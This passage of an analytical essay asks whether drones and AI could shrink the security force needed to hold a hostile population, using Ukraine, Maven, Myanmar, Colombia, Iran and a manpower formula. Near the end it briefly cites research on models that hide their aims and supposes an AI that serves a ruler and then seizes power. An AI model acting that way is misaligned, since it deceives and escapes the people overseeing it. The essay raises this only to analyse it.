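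Lasar's Group has about 1,700 people. It stations a ground crew every 10 kilometres along its part of the front and a reconnaissance team every 20. Covering the entire 1,200-kilometre front at that spacing would take 180 teams, and even then the group would have more than nine people per team. Some of the 1,700 are pilots who work between the teams, but many must be doing something other than flying.

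Having one operator control a group of drones was also still far from normal in 2026. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* states that nobody has used swarms at any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields, and that most so-called swarms are several drones under one operator. Swarmer wants to replace all drone operators eventually, but Kryzhanivska found in *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (2026) that nobody in the field would predict when.

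The manpower needed for drone crews also includes their instructors. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use just a drone's self-steering functions in between half an hour and a day. *Teaching the humans in the loop* (Matlack and Gill, 2026) reports that future pilots at one Ukrainian army centre train for five weeks before they specialise. Three Ukrainian charities alone have trained more than 250,000 people in drone-related skills since 2022. Pilots also have to keep learning, because a drone built today may be vulnerable to new jamming in six months.

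### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The analysts behind a Reaper are easier to replace than its mechanics, and Watling notes that automation has already reduced the number of analysts. The US military also uses software called Maven Smart System to find and choose targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that an American army corps using it needed about 20 people to match a targeting team from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000.

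Most of the saving came from the work around analysis, such as collecting and moving data. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the officer who founded the Maven project recalled that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. They moved information by hand between eight or nine systems. Maven puts the feeds on one map and draws a box around anything that looks like a target. A person checks each possible target, and the software then suggests which aircraft or gun could hit it soonest.

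The corps achieved this in exercises, where nobody was trying to deceive it as an enemy would. The result also concerns military targets such as vehicles and guns. Finding a resistance member among a million residents takes informers and house visits, which the software doesn't replace.

The US military has used the manpower saved to do more work. Maven helped it strike over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what it could have done before. The software had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates that it had about 80,000 a year later, based on the supplier's claim that the number doubles every six months. Many users probably spend only part of their day on it, so the increase does not mean 60,000 extra jobs, but there is no sign that the military got rid of its analysts.

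Ukraine has a similar example, closer to police work. Griselda is a program that transcribes intercepted Russian calls and picks out names and places. Its founder estimates that it cuts the labour involved by 99 percent. The estimate is plausible for transcription, which software does very cheaply. In 2025 people still did most of the work of analysing Ukraine's drone video, but software has probably taken over more of it since.

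### Crews outside the territory

An occupier could keep many of its operators and analysts at home, where they would not need soldiers to protect them. The convoy that Watling joined could then do without most of its members. Distance is no longer much of an obstacle to flying a drone. Russia steered long-range drones over the Starlink satellite network until Ukraine restricted Russia's access in February 2026, as Zagorodnyuk recounts in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026). As that case shows, a distant crew can lose its connection suddenly.

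Moving people out of the territory reduces the total less. Staffing a post around the clock takes about five people at home, compared with six soldiers if the post is in the territory and the army rotates its units. The occupier therefore saves about one person in six, plus the people who would have protected those soldiers. It can save more if the same analysts cover several provinces, since one province may be quiet while another is busy.

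Some of the crew has to stay close to the machines, because jobs such as changing a battery can't be done remotely. The Ukrainian robot that held an intersection for 45 days needed servicing every two days. Matthew Fecteau writes in Global Security Review that if the support staff are concentrated on a few bases, those bases become the targets, so the robots may only move the danger elsewhere.

### How large the drone forces have become

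Ukraine and Russia have both put many people into drone units. Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, writes that Ukraine's drone units make up 20 percent of its force and cause over 80 percent of Russian casualties. President Zelensky said in January 2025 that the army had 880,000 people, so about 175,000 would be in drone units.

The Unmanned Systems Forces, Ukraine's separate drone branch, are much smaller because most drone units belong to ordinary brigades. In the summer of 2025 the branch had 2.2 percent of Ukraine's defence personnel and aimed to reach 5 percent, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drone forces aim to reach 5% of total military*. It flew about 402,000 missions in 100 days. If it had about 19,000 people (2.2 percent of 880,000), it flew roughly one mission a day for every five of them. Its warehouse stock, which included 460 freight and supply vehicles,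 200 pickup trucks and 900 mobile jammers, also suggests a lot of support work.

According to the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, Russia's drone troops grew from 86,000 at the start of 2026 to 114,000 in early May, and Russia planned to have 168,000 by the end of the year. The commander warned that some of these numbers might be inflated (Buderatskyi and Protz, 2026, *Russia plans to expand UAV units to a force of 168,000 troops*).

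On Zagorodnyuk's figures, someone in a drone unit accounts for at least 16 times as many enemy casualties as someone elsewhere in the force, so the growth does not mean that drones waste labour. But casualties do not measure the work of the rest of the force, which includes cooks, medics and the infantry who hold the trenches. Both armies have also used drones to kill more of the enemy, so their size is weak evidence of how many people they would need to do only as much as they did before.

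Some American officers expect smaller forces. *Developing Alternative Manning Strategies to Maintain the Combat Effectiveness* (Cook, Hall and Spanton, 2025) recommends a smaller force for the United States, mainly because fewer young people are fit and willing to serve. A supply convoy of 15 to 20 trucks now takes 30 to 40 soldiers, and self-driving trucks would need fewer. The three officers also expect the military to need new repair staff and people to defend the trucks against hackers. Mark Milley, the most senior US officer until 2023, predicted that robots would make up as much as a third of the American military within 10 to 15 years and that troop numbers would probably fall, according to Axios' *One-third of U.S. military could be robotic, Milley predicts*. He may be right, but robots could also reach a third of the force if the military added them without cutting troops.

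### The formula

The saving in any one function depends on three numbers. *M* is the number of people who do the work now, *a* is the share of it that machines take over, and *c* is the crew cost. Machines replace *aM* people and need *c* new people for each of them, so the number afterwards is

*M*(1 − *a* + *ac*)

For example, if machines take over 60 percent of the work of 100 guards (*a* = 0.6) and need 0.3 people for each guard they replace (*c* = 0.3), then 40 guards remain and 18 new people join them, for a total of 58. The share saved is *a*(1 − *c*), or 42 percent.

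The size of the whole force is the sum of this figure for presence, intelligence gathering, movement control, guarding and administration, plus *R*, the extra people needed to respond to attacks and defend against enemy drones.

The number of operators needed for each person replaced depends heavily on how the force organises the machines. In the earlier guard-post example, six people ran the cameras that replaced 15 guards, or 0.4 operators per guard. When ten sites shared a monitoring desk, 15 people ran the cameras that replaced 150 guards, or 0.1 operators per guard.

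### A province of one million

A hostile province of one million residents needs 20,000 security personnel by the usual rule of thumb. The table divides them among the five functions and assumes a crew cost of 0.3 throughout and an *R* of zero. The division and all the shares are also assumptions. The 2,000 people in administration are security staff who handle permits, registers and the force's own paperwork. This figure excludes the province's teachers and pension clerks.

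| Function | People now | Share machines take (assumed) | People replaced | New crew | People afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 7,000 | 0.2 | 1,400 | 420 | 6,020 |
| Intelligence gathering | 2,000 | 0.7 | 1,400 | 420 | 1,020 |
| Movement control | 4,000 | 0.5 | 2,000 | 600 | 2,600 |
| Guarding | 5,000 | 0.6 | 3,000 | 900 | 2,900 |
| Administration | 2,000 | 0.6 | 1,200 | 360 | 1,160 |
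| Total | 20,000 | | 9,000 | 2,700 | 13,700 |

The machines do 45 percent of the work, but the force shrinks by only about 32 percent because the machines need a crew of 2,700. The resulting force of 13,700 is still more than twice as large per resident as India's was in Punjab. If 1,800 of the crew worked from outside the province, 11,900 security personnel would be inside it, but the occupier would still have to pay all 13,700.

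Intelligence gathering has the largest percentage saving but employs few people to begin with. Even if it needed nobody, the total would fall only to 12,680. Presence matters much more because it accounts for 44 percent of the remaining force.

Changing one assumption at a time gives very different totals:

| Change from the first table | Total |
|---|---|
| Crew cost of 0.1 | 11,900 |
| Crew cost of 0.6 | 16,400 |
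| Crew cost of 1 | 20,000 |
| Crew cost of 1.2 | 21,800 |
| Machines take half of presence instead of a fifth | 12,230 |
| Extra response and counter-drone force of 2,000 | 15,700 |

If Watling is right that robots can increase the number of people a force needs, they require more than one person for every person they replace. An occupier might still want them because they keep its soldiers alive or let it do more, but they would not save manpower.

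Suppose machines do all the work in the other four functions and need no crew anywhere, which is far beyond what they can do at present. If they still do only a fifth of the work of presence, the province needs 5,600 people, about as many per resident as India had in Punjab.

Cutting the force from 20,000 people to 1,000 is a 95 percent reduction, so *a*(1 − *c*) has to average 0.95 across the whole force. That is impossible if *c* is 0.3, because 6,000 people would remain even if machines did all the work. If machines did all the work, *c* could be at most 0.05, or one crew member for every 20 people replaced. Even if the other four functions needed nobody, machines would have to reduce the number of people who provide presence by 86 percent.

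The formula treats each function as if different people performed it. Since one patrol often performs several functions, the actual saving could be smaller at first and then increase suddenly when whole patrols become unnecessary.

### Which numbers have evidence behind them

The starting figure of 20,000 is at the top of the range in Quinlivan's historical cases. If a province needed only 10 per thousand, that would save more people than all the machines in the first table do. The division among functions is a guess, since the historical figures don't separate soldiers and police by task.

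Police drones offer some evidence on presence. In Maryland and California, they removed the need to send an officer in about 19 percent of the cases they flew to, which is close to the assumed fifth. However, answering calls is only part of presence, and the share would probably be lower in a hostile city. It would be much higher if robots could make arrests.

The assumed share for intelligence gathering fits the results from Maven fairly well, though the comparison requires another guess, that half of the 2,000 people sort information. If software replaces 99 percent of that half, while the others keep recruiting informers and visiting addresses, 1,010 people remain, compared with 1,020 in the table.

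Evidence on movement control and guarding comes mainly from places with little violence. The UN force in Cyprus gave up most of its permanent observation posts, which suggests that much of the work of keeping watch can be cut, but it did so before it had cameras there. For administration, the Dutch government's target is a 15 percent cut, much lower than the 42 percent in the table.

The crew requirement of 0.3 is a guess. Counts such as three people per mission or five bombers per pilot cover only some of the crew and leave out how many people the machines replaced. Matlack and Gill call the staffing of uncrewed systems "chronically under-researched". The crew requirement is probably much lower for software, such as a program that reads permit applications, than for ground robots, which can get stuck in mud. It should fall over time as operators supervise more machines, but repair work will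 be slower to automate.

An *R* of zero is almost certainly too low. Watling points out that an army facing enemy drones needs air defence and jamming specialists it did not need before. Euromaidan Press' *Syrskyi* (2026) reports that Ukraine has been forming new units to hunt Russian drone crews. A resistance would have far fewer drones than Russia, so the province's *R* might be a few hundred or a few thousand. An *R* of 6,300 would cancel the saving. South Korea's plan comes close to this, because it would turn surplus border guards into response forces.

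## How a hostile population can use or defeat the same technology

The calculation for the hypothetical province assumes that the resistance does not respond to the machines. In practice, its members would hide better, break some of the machines and buy their own drones, and the occupying force would then adapt too. The number of people the force needs therefore depends on what both sides do.

Each response by the resistance changes a different number in the formula. Avoiding detection lowers *a*, the share of the work that machines do, because soldiers have to find the people the machines miss. Damaging or blinding the machines raises *c*, the crew that the machines need, because more people have to repair and guard them. Attacks with cheap drones raise *R*, which includes the people who defend against the drones.

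Modest changes in three assumptions would cancel most of the reduction in personnel. Suppose machines take over 35 percent of the work instead of 45 percent, each person they replace requires 0.6 crew members instead of 0.3, and 2,000 extra people defend against drones. The province then needs 20,000 × (1 − 0.35 + 0.35 × 0.6) + 2,000 = 19,200 security personnel, a reduction of 800 instead of 6,300.

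### Hiding from the machines and breaking them

An analyst at the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, says in Latin America Reports' *Report warns of risks of Colombia president’s hardline military strategy* that Colombia's armed groups "blend into the communities they control". The groups also use drones to see troops coming. Cameras save the army little work if they cannot distinguish fighters from farmers, because it still needs informers and patrols to do so. But people who avoid phones and main roads to stay hidden organise more slowly, so surveillance can weaken a resistance group even when it leads to no arrests.

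An occupying force may not need many people to repair the cheap cameras that residents break. If a city has 2,000 cameras and residents break 1 percent of them every day, the force has to make 20 repair visits a day. A technician with an escort of six might manage four visits a day, so five such teams could keep up. That would take about 50 people once days off are included. If residents broke 5 percent a day, the force would need about 250 people.

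Large machines are a bigger problem because one attack can affect a whole region, so they need human guards of their own. On 25 April 2026, explosives dropped from drones temporarily disabled a radar that covers much of south-western Colombia, according to El Cronista's *Ataque con drones y explosivos dejó fuera de servicio un radar aéreo*. Fighters in Niger broke into military drone hangars and damaged several aircraft, as Al Jazeera's *Are 'low-cost, high-impact' drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?* (2026) reports. In 2023, Hamas disabled much of the surveillance along Israel's Gaza barrier within minutes.

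### Myanmar's army lost posts and then caught up

Myanmar's resistance groups began using armed drones in December 2021, ten months after the coup. By mid-2025, ACLED, a group that monitors conflicts, had recorded more than 2,100 of their drone strikes in over 600 places (*The war from the sky*, 2025). The real number is higher because ACLED counts all strikes on one place in one day as a single event and leaves out strikes during battles.

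The drones helped Myanmar's resistance take territory. It captured 28 towns in Operation 1027, an offensive that began in late 2023, according to ACLED's *Ahead of elections, Myanmar’s military capitalizes on foreign support*. Thousands of fighters took part on the ground, so drones did not achieve this alone. The army lost so many soldiers and so much land that it could no longer station troops in many parts of the country.

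Besides conscripting soldiers, Myanmar's army formed a drone unit and installed jammers at almost all its major bases to cut the link between drones and their pilots. One small resistance group told ACLED that it went back to fighting on foot after losing seven drones. Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar* (2026) lists 40 drone strikes by the army and 12 by resistance forces in a tally up to 25 February 2026.

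ACLED concludes that drones make up for some of the Myanmar army's shortage of soldiers, but the army still needs many soldiers. It has retaken ground by combining drones with massed infantry, according to The Star's *Junta regains ground with drones, 'human waves'* (2025). Ordinary air strikes remained its most frequent tactic that year. Jamming did not always save the army's bases. At Falam, in the west, resistance fighters captured its last position in the town with rifles.

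The army's drones have also killed many of the people it wants to govern. Of at least 191 people killed in its drone strikes by May 2025, at least 158 were civilians.

### Sahelian armies lost posts and roads

Armed groups have used drones less often in the Sahel, but the armies there were less prepared. *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) counted 245 drone incidents in seven countries between September 2023 and early July 2026, or about seven a month. Of these, 69 percent hit fixed sites such as bases and militia camps. Defenders used counter-drone equipment in only ten cases, so the governments had evidently not added many counter-drone crews.

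In April 2026 JNIM and the FLA, a Tuareg-led separatist group, seized parts of Kidal, which Mali had retaken with the help of its own drones in 2023. Three months later the army and its Russian partners held a base at Anefis through a six-day battle but did not control the roads around it, according to ACLED's *Is the Malian military losing against JNIM?* (2026). On 18 July the two groups ambushed a convoy in the same part of the country, and JNIM overran another camp in central Mali that day. The ambush suggests that convoys need stronger escorts, but nobody seems to have published figures on whether escorts have grown.

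Drones are only part of the reason for these losses, because the armed groups still use rifles and roadside bombs far more often.

Counter-drone equipment would not let the armies remove their ordinary guards. Lyammouri and Milnes simulated attacks in which fighters arrive on the ground while drones strike from above. Equipment that soldiers carry stopped 29 percent of the drones, compared with 10 percent at an undefended site, but casualties hardly fell because the fighters on the ground completed the attack. More expensive systems cut expected losses by 48 to 89 percent, depending on the type of site. Pipelines still needed mobile patrols because equipment at a pumping station cannot protect the pipe between stations. The exact percentages come from a model and deserve little weight, but jammers surely would not stop fighters who arrive on motorcycles.

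### Colombia needed more guards

Colombia's defence ministry counted 333 drone attacks that hit the security forces in 2025, up from 61 in 2024, according to the United Nations Mine Action Service's *Uncrewed aircraft systems with explosive payloads* (2026). Armed groups made another 318 drone attacks by 1 October 2026, or one every 20 hours (The Rio Times' *Drone Attacks Outpace Colombia’s Defences* (2026)). Cheap drones explain only part of the increase, because the groups also grew from about 15,000 members in 2022 to 27,000 in 2025, and the new president ended peace talks and stepped up military operations in August 2026.

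Colombia's army created a drone battalion in October 2025. UNMAS reports that it has nearly 250 specialists, while *State response*, by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), reports 400 pilots. Either number is small for a country of more than 50 million people, and much of the extra work falls on ordinary guards. Soldiers at a single oil pumping station shot down 50 drones in 15 days, according to OODA Loop's *How $600 Drones Are Outsmarting Colombia’s Billion-Dollar Military*. When a drone apparently dropped an explosive on a police station in El Pital in November 2026, injuring one officer, the president sent troops (The Rio Times' *Drone Hits Colombian Police Station* (2026)). There is little evidence that Colombia has given up posts because of drones, and little data on how its convoys have changed.

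Defending a post can also harm its neighbours. A week after the attack in El Pital, drones attacked the police headquarters in Cúcuta. Jamming reportedly made some of them miss, and the attack damaged more than 60 homes and injured three people (Alsema, 2026, *Illegal armed group carries out first urban drone attack*). Residents may blame the attackers, but some will also want the police to move away, and few will want a new police post on their street.

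The province's drone defences would probably need more people than a battalion like Colombia's. If the province had 100 police stations, bases and power stations, keeping two people at each on constant watch for drones would take 1,000 people, because each round-the-clock position needs five. That is about a sixth of the 6,300 people that the machines save. Automatic detection might halve the number, but it would not replace the soldiers a president sends after an attack.

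### Who gains from cheap drones?

Many analysts think that small groups gain from this technology. Analysts writing in War on the Rocks argue that drones let Colombian armed groups contest control of the air, which was unthinkable in the 2000s, when American-supplied helicopters could operate there with almost no danger. The drones are cheap, and criminals do not need permits. Drug traffickers can buy dozens online, while Colombia's military makes eight of its latest model a month, according to WBHM's *Colombia deploys armed drones in escalating fight against drug gangs*.

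A resistance with no analysts could also use open AI models, which anyone can download and run, to translate documents or sort through reports, and the developer could not switch them off. There is much less evidence about this than about drones. The state can download the same models, and it also has the phone records, camera footage and registers that make them most useful.

Others expect states to win because they can buy more, control networks and supplies, and disarm or disconnect residents. Their best example is Myanmar, where the analyst who wrote ACLED's report told DW that resistance drone units could not match the military's resources (DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* (2025)). The Sahel also offers some support. Lyammouri and Milnes judge that a shortage of drones, not of skill, probably keeps the groups there from doing more damage.

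The argument that the technology favors states is convincing when two armies fight over a town, because numbers matter there, but it is weaker on whether states would need fewer people to hold territory. A resistance can keep 1,000 people watching the sky without winning the contest in the air, and it can choose which of the 100 sites to attack. Myanmar's army gained the advantage in drones but still had to conscript young men to retake territory.

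### Cutting off drones and the internet

Import controls seem to have worked in Myanmar, with China's help. In September 2024 the government asked China to block exports of drone parts to the resistance, and it reportedly ordered the arrest of people who sold them inside the country. An agricultural drone that cost about $3,000 in 2023 cost around $6,250 by 2025, an expert told ACLED, though border closures, inflation and a weaker currency also pushed up the price. China makes most of the world's small drones and wanted the army to survive, so few other governments could expect as much help from a neighbour.

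Colombia has had less success. Its government proposed a law in July 2025 to regulate drone imports and make owners register, but the Senate was still reviewing it in October. Registration would mostly affect farmers and film crews unless police also searched homes for unregistered drones and seized them, which would require officers on the ground.

Shutting down the internet takes very few people, because a government can order the phone companies to do it. The digital rights group Access Now counted 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, including 85 in Myanmar.

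There is little good evidence that internet shutdowns reduce resistance. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour studied Egypt's shutdown of 28 January 2011 and found that protests spread to more parts of Cairo, as people went out to see what was happening and met face to face. In India, Jan Rydzak found that shutdowns tended to coincide with an increase in violent protest, perhaps because a peaceful march takes more coordination than a riot. Both studied mainly unarmed crowds. In Syria's civil war, Anita Gohdes found that government forces killed more people during blackouts, which suggests that the army used them to support its offensives. A shutdown may therefore help an army attack a place without helping it hold that place.

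Mobile internet shutdowns can also interfere with drones that use mobile networks. Russian regions repeatedly imposed them in 2025 for this reason. The shutdowns stopped card payments and taxi apps, and Ukrainian drone attacks continued.

An occupier that relies on AI has more to lose from an internet shutdown than older occupiers did. Residents who are offline produce no messages for its software to sort, cannot send tips and cannot use the app that pays their pensions. The force can keep a separate network for its own cameras and drones, but it would still lose much of the information that lets it manage with fewer people.

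### When the machines fail together

Human guards mostly fail one at a time. If each of 100 guards independently has a 2 percent chance of falling asleep on a given night, an average of two will fall asleep each night, and ten or more will do so only about once in 80 years.

Now suppose 100 cameras share a network that is down on 1 percent of nights. All 100 are out at once on three or four nights a year, although the average of one camera out per night makes them look twice as reliable as the guards. This is *correlated failure*, in which one fault or attack disables many machines together. The outage is worse if the resistance causes it, because the resistance can then attack that night.

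A single software fault can disable many machines at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers worldwide. A year later a software fault took down the Starlink satellite network for about two and a half hours, and the commander of Ukraine's drone forces said it was down along the entire front.

Machines that are not networked can also have the same weakness. In Latin America Reports' *Colombia's top military commander says army facing increasingly sophisticated drones* (2026), the defence analyst Camilo Mendoza says that all of Colombia's anti-drone systems work on the same principle and have no effect on some newer drones. Every base that relies on these systems became more vulnerable when those drones appeared, even though the systems had not malfunctioned.

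Human guards can also fail together, though a power cut or a bad software update does not make them leave their posts. Half a garrison may be on holiday, as at Nahal Oz in 2023. Soldiers may also desert in large numbers once they think their side is losing, as happened when the Afghan army collapsed in August 2021.

A force that relies on machines therefore needs people who can take over when the machines stop. In the province, machines replace 9,000 people who would otherwise staff 1,800 posts around the clock. If a quarter of those posts cannot stand empty for an hour, the force needs 450 people always awake and close by, which takes 2,250 people in total and reduces the saving from 6,300 people to 4,050. If half the posts were that urgent, the reserve would be 4,500 people and the saving 1,800, and at 70 percent there would be no saving.

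A longer outage does not need a much larger reserve, because the force can call in off-duty personnel and put everyone on twelve-hour shifts for a week or two. The reserve is mainly for the first few hours, before anyone else can get there. The force cannot count its response teams as part of the reserve, because an attack is likely to keep them busy then.

Dividing the machines among separate networks would reduce the reserve needed. With four networks that never failed together, a reserve of about 560 people could cover the urgent posts on whichever one went down. But the networks would need different software, power supplies and cables, since one bad update, for example, could otherwise stop all four. Running four different systems also takes more technicians than running one.

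## Whether a small loyal cadre could hold a hostile population

A ruler also needs the security force to obey. The calculations for the hypothetical province treat all security personnel as reliable, but soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and police sometimes abandon their posts. If machines replaced most of these people, the ruler could rely on a *cadre*, a small group of loyal people who would direct the machines and do the remaining work. A cadre of 1,000 in the province would mean one member for every thousand residents.

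### Why rulers have needed helpers

Around 1552, Étienne de La Boétie, then a French law student, argued in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* that a tyrant stays in power through a chain of people who profit from his rule, not through weapons. Five or six close associates share the plunder, 600 people profit under them, the 600 promote another 6,000, and in the end millions have some reason to want the tyranny to last. Roman emperors' guards, he claimed, killed more emperors than they saved.

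David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that the governed are always stronger than their rulers because there are more of them. Rulers therefore depend on opinion, meaning people's beliefs about whether the government benefits them and has a right to rule. An emperor might drive unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion".

In *On Violence* (1969), the political theorist Arendt applied this to modern weapons. She wrote that governments have always been far better armed than their residents, but that this helps them only while soldiers and police obey. In the Hungarian revolution of 1956, weapons changed hands within hours. Arendt saw robot soldiers as a possible exception, because they could remove the human factor and let "one man with a push button" destroy anyone he liked. *Artificial Intelligence and Total Domination*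 (Berkowitz, 2022) connected this remark to AI and drones.

The timing was harder to predict. Arendt's *Reflections on Violence* (1969) quotes a forecast that robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years", but almost six decades later Ukraine still needs infantry in its trenches.

### Replacing the helpers with AI

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the modern version of the argument. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, and this dependence spreads power through society. Sufficiently advanced AI could do all their jobs while obeying one person or a small group. Strikes would then lose much of their effect, and the ruler could eventually replace even close allies.

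Forethought is mostly concerned with how someone might take power. Controlling a hostile population for years afterwards is a different job, and a small cadre could do it only if five premises held:

1. Mass refusal is what limits rulers.
2. Machines can do the work of all five functions: presence, intelligence gathering, movement control, guarding and administration.
3. The machines obey the cadre.
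4. The cadre stays united.
5. The ruler does not need the residents' labour or consent.

### Does refusal limit rulers?

There is good evidence that people can bring down rulers by refusing to cooperate. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to remove a government, end an occupation or win independence. Mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for armed ones. Success was more likely when members of the security forces changed sides. People may not start a campaign that looks hopeless, so these rates probably overstate an average population's chances.

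Military rulers may also be unable to run a country alone. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson told the podcaster Daniel Filan about officers in Ghana who seized power and later gave it up because so many parts of society were dissatisfied. Davidson suggested that with good enough AI, such rulers might have replaced the people who would not cooperate.

But many hated rulers survive, and Hume explained why in *Of the Original Contract*. A usurper can often rule a people "a hundred times more numerous than his partizans", which is ten supporters per thousand residents, half the ratio planners use. He stops his opponents from meeting, so they never learn how many of them there are. Even his own men may want him gone but not dare to tell each other. Davidson similarly describes soldiers who may hate the government but obey because they expect everyone else to.

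One officer's refusal rarely stops a crackdown. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead troops against protesters in Beijing. The leadership removed him, and his army marched into the city in June under other commanders.

Residents' refusal limits a ruler mainly when it spreads to the people with weapons or to workers the ruler cannot replace. Enforcers obey on most days, so replacing them with robots would not make the force more obedient on those days. Robots would matter most in the rare crisis when thousands of soldiers might refuse orders at once.

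### What human enforcers did in Iran

In Iran's crackdown of January 2026, the enforcers did obey. Merchants in Tehran closed their shops on 28 December 2025 as the currency collapsed. According to the UK government's *Country bulletin Iran* (2026), protests then spread to 200 towns and cities in all 31 provinces, the largest since the 1979 revolution.

United Nations investigators received credible reports that security forces had orders to carry out a "decisive" crackdown without restraint, according to UN News' *Fact-finding mission urges Iran to end protest violence and restore internet* (2026). Amnesty International's *What happened at the protests in Iran* (2026) describes men firing rifles and shotguns at protesters from streets and rooftops, often aiming at the head or torso. The shooters came from the Revolutionary Guards, the Guards' volunteer militia (the Basij), the police and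 plain-clothes units. Most of the killing took place on 8 and 9 January. Witnesses in the northern city of Rasht told The Jerusalem Post that officers on motorcycles and masked Basij members shot people who had fled into the bazaar and ran out when it caught fire.

By 28 January a human rights news agency had confirmed 6,221 deaths and was investigating another 17,091. The British bulletin gives estimates of 12,000 to 20,000 deaths for mid-January. The killing worked in the narrow sense that observers recorded only one protest in the two weeks after 14 January.

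The government also cut off the internet and telephone lines on 8 January, but some Iranians had illegal Starlink terminals that jamming did not fully block. Agents had to find and confiscate these by hand.

Arrests followed, and the same news agency counted 42,324 in the first month, about 1,400 a day. In September, Iran's police chief put the total at only 6,000, according to Anadolu Agency's *Iran police chief says 6,000 people arrested so far over January protests* (2026). The higher figure is more believable, because the UN's *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026) also refers to tens of thousands of detainees.

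Reuters' *Iran’s wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026) reports that security forces dragged a 15-year-old boy out of bed, and that he next appeared blindfolded in a video of a forced confession. It also describes a student, already jailed once for filming a protest, whom investigators summoned and accused of helping to kill an official. Intelligence officers kept visiting the family of Zahra, a 23-year-old studying in Turkey, and threatened to arrest her mother over Zahra's Instagram posts. Many Iranians told Reuters that fear was keeping people off the streets.

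Machines could have done much of this. Software can find the Instagram posts, match faces in protest videos and phone the mother with a threat. Armed drones could have done much of the shooting, and Iran makes plenty of them. It presumably used men with rifles because it had enough men willing to shoot. Machines could not have pulled the boy out of bed, searched homes for satellite terminals or brought the student in if he had ignored the summons. The threats also depended on those arrests, since a recorded voice would frighten Zahra's mother much less if officers never came for anyone.

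Iran did not necessarily need a very large force. It has about 92 million people, so 42,324 arrests in a month come to about 15 a day for every million residents. If each arrest takes eight people three hours, a cadre of 1,000 per million could make them all using an average of 15 of the 200 people it has on duty at any time. The harder problem is that crowds came out in many towns on the same nights. Iran's population was also not fully hostile. Some Iranians still support the government enough to serve in the Basij, and most protesters had no guns. Eight people might not have been enough for one arrest if armed neighbours had been waiting for them.

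The fear has not ended all refusal either. On 16 September 2026, shopkeepers in several western cities closed to mark the anniversary of Mahsa Amini's death in custody, which set off the 2022 protests. Iran International's *Security forces deploy as shops in western Iran strike* (2026), which relies on videos and messages sent to the exile broadcaster, reports that security forces spread out across those cities. The government still wanted security personnel on the street eight months after the massacre.

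### The machines of 2026 and the machines in the argument

Forethought's argument that machines could replace a ruler's helpers assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as military strategy and public administration, and robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. In April 2025, Forethought called these capabilities far beyond existing AI, though many researchers and company leaders thought them plausible within five or ten years.

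Falling costs are a good reason to take the second premise seriously. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. Keeping one robot on a post all year would cost about $158,000 at $18 an hour, but less than $9,000 at under $1. For the province's 4,000 posts, the yearly cost would fall from about $630 million to about $35 million, which even a poor government might be able to afford.

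But price matters only if the robots can do the job, and in late 2026 they still cannot search a home properly or make an arrest. Even with generous assumptions about the machines, the province needs 13,700 people. A cadre of 1,000 would be enough only if each member replaced at least 20 people.

These two obstacles may disappear together, because both come largely from robots' poor hands and balance. A robot that can handcuff a struggling man without hurting him can probably also change a battery or pull another robot out of a ditch. Better hands would let machines take over more of the work and reduce the crew they need. The second premise might therefore become true quite suddenly, but this is a forecast, and nobody has tested such robots against a population that wants to break them.

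Existing machines can still make a ruler less dependent on unreliable enforcers. Suppose 2,000 of the province's 20,000 enforcers would refuse to shoot in a crisis. If machines let the ruler cut the force to 13,700, he can dismiss all 2,000, along with 4,300 others. Removing the 2,000 might be worth more to him than the wages he saves. But he first has to know who they are, and people thinking of refusing have good reason to hide it. If he dismissed 6,300 enforcers at random, about 1,370 of those who would refuse would remain, still 10 percent of the force.

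### Would the machines obey?

Human enforcers expect pay and respect, and may have relatives among the people they are ordered to control. A ruler could train AI to obey without pay or respect, and it would have no family ties to the population. Forethought notes that today's military AI is designed only to follow instructions, leaving legal questions to human operators. Davidson told Filan that current American law might allow robot soldiers that just follow the president's orders.

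AI would not be this loyal by default. Developers train their models to refuse some harmful requests, and Forethought expects pressure to make military and government AI follow both the law and its leaders. A developer might also secretly make the AI loyal to somebody else. Researchers have already built experimental models that hide their aims until they have a chance to act on them. In the worst case for the ruler, the AI has aims of its own, helps him as long as that serves them, and then takes power itself.

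A ruler could try to avoid depending on developers by downloading an open model and training the refusals out of it. A foreign company could then no longer cut off his access, as Microsoft did to part of an Israeli intelligence unit. But he would have to judge the retrained model from tests, which imitate a real revolt poorly. If he missed a flaw, it would probably affect every copy at once.

The second and third premises are hard to satisfy together. A program that matches faces on camera has no aims, so a ruler can rely on it about as much as on a rifle, but it cannot govern a province. AI that could govern one would have to understand what people want, plan ahead and handle conflicting orders, and it is much harder to be sure whom it would serve. A ruler could use only simple programs and have people connect them, but that would take more people.

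### Would the cadre hold together?

La Boétie would have doubted that a small loyal cadre could hold a hostile population. He wrote of a tyrant's associates that "fear alone holds them together", and he listed emperors killed by those closest to them. Stephanus, a member of the imperial household, killed Domitian, and one of Commodus's mistresses helped to kill him.

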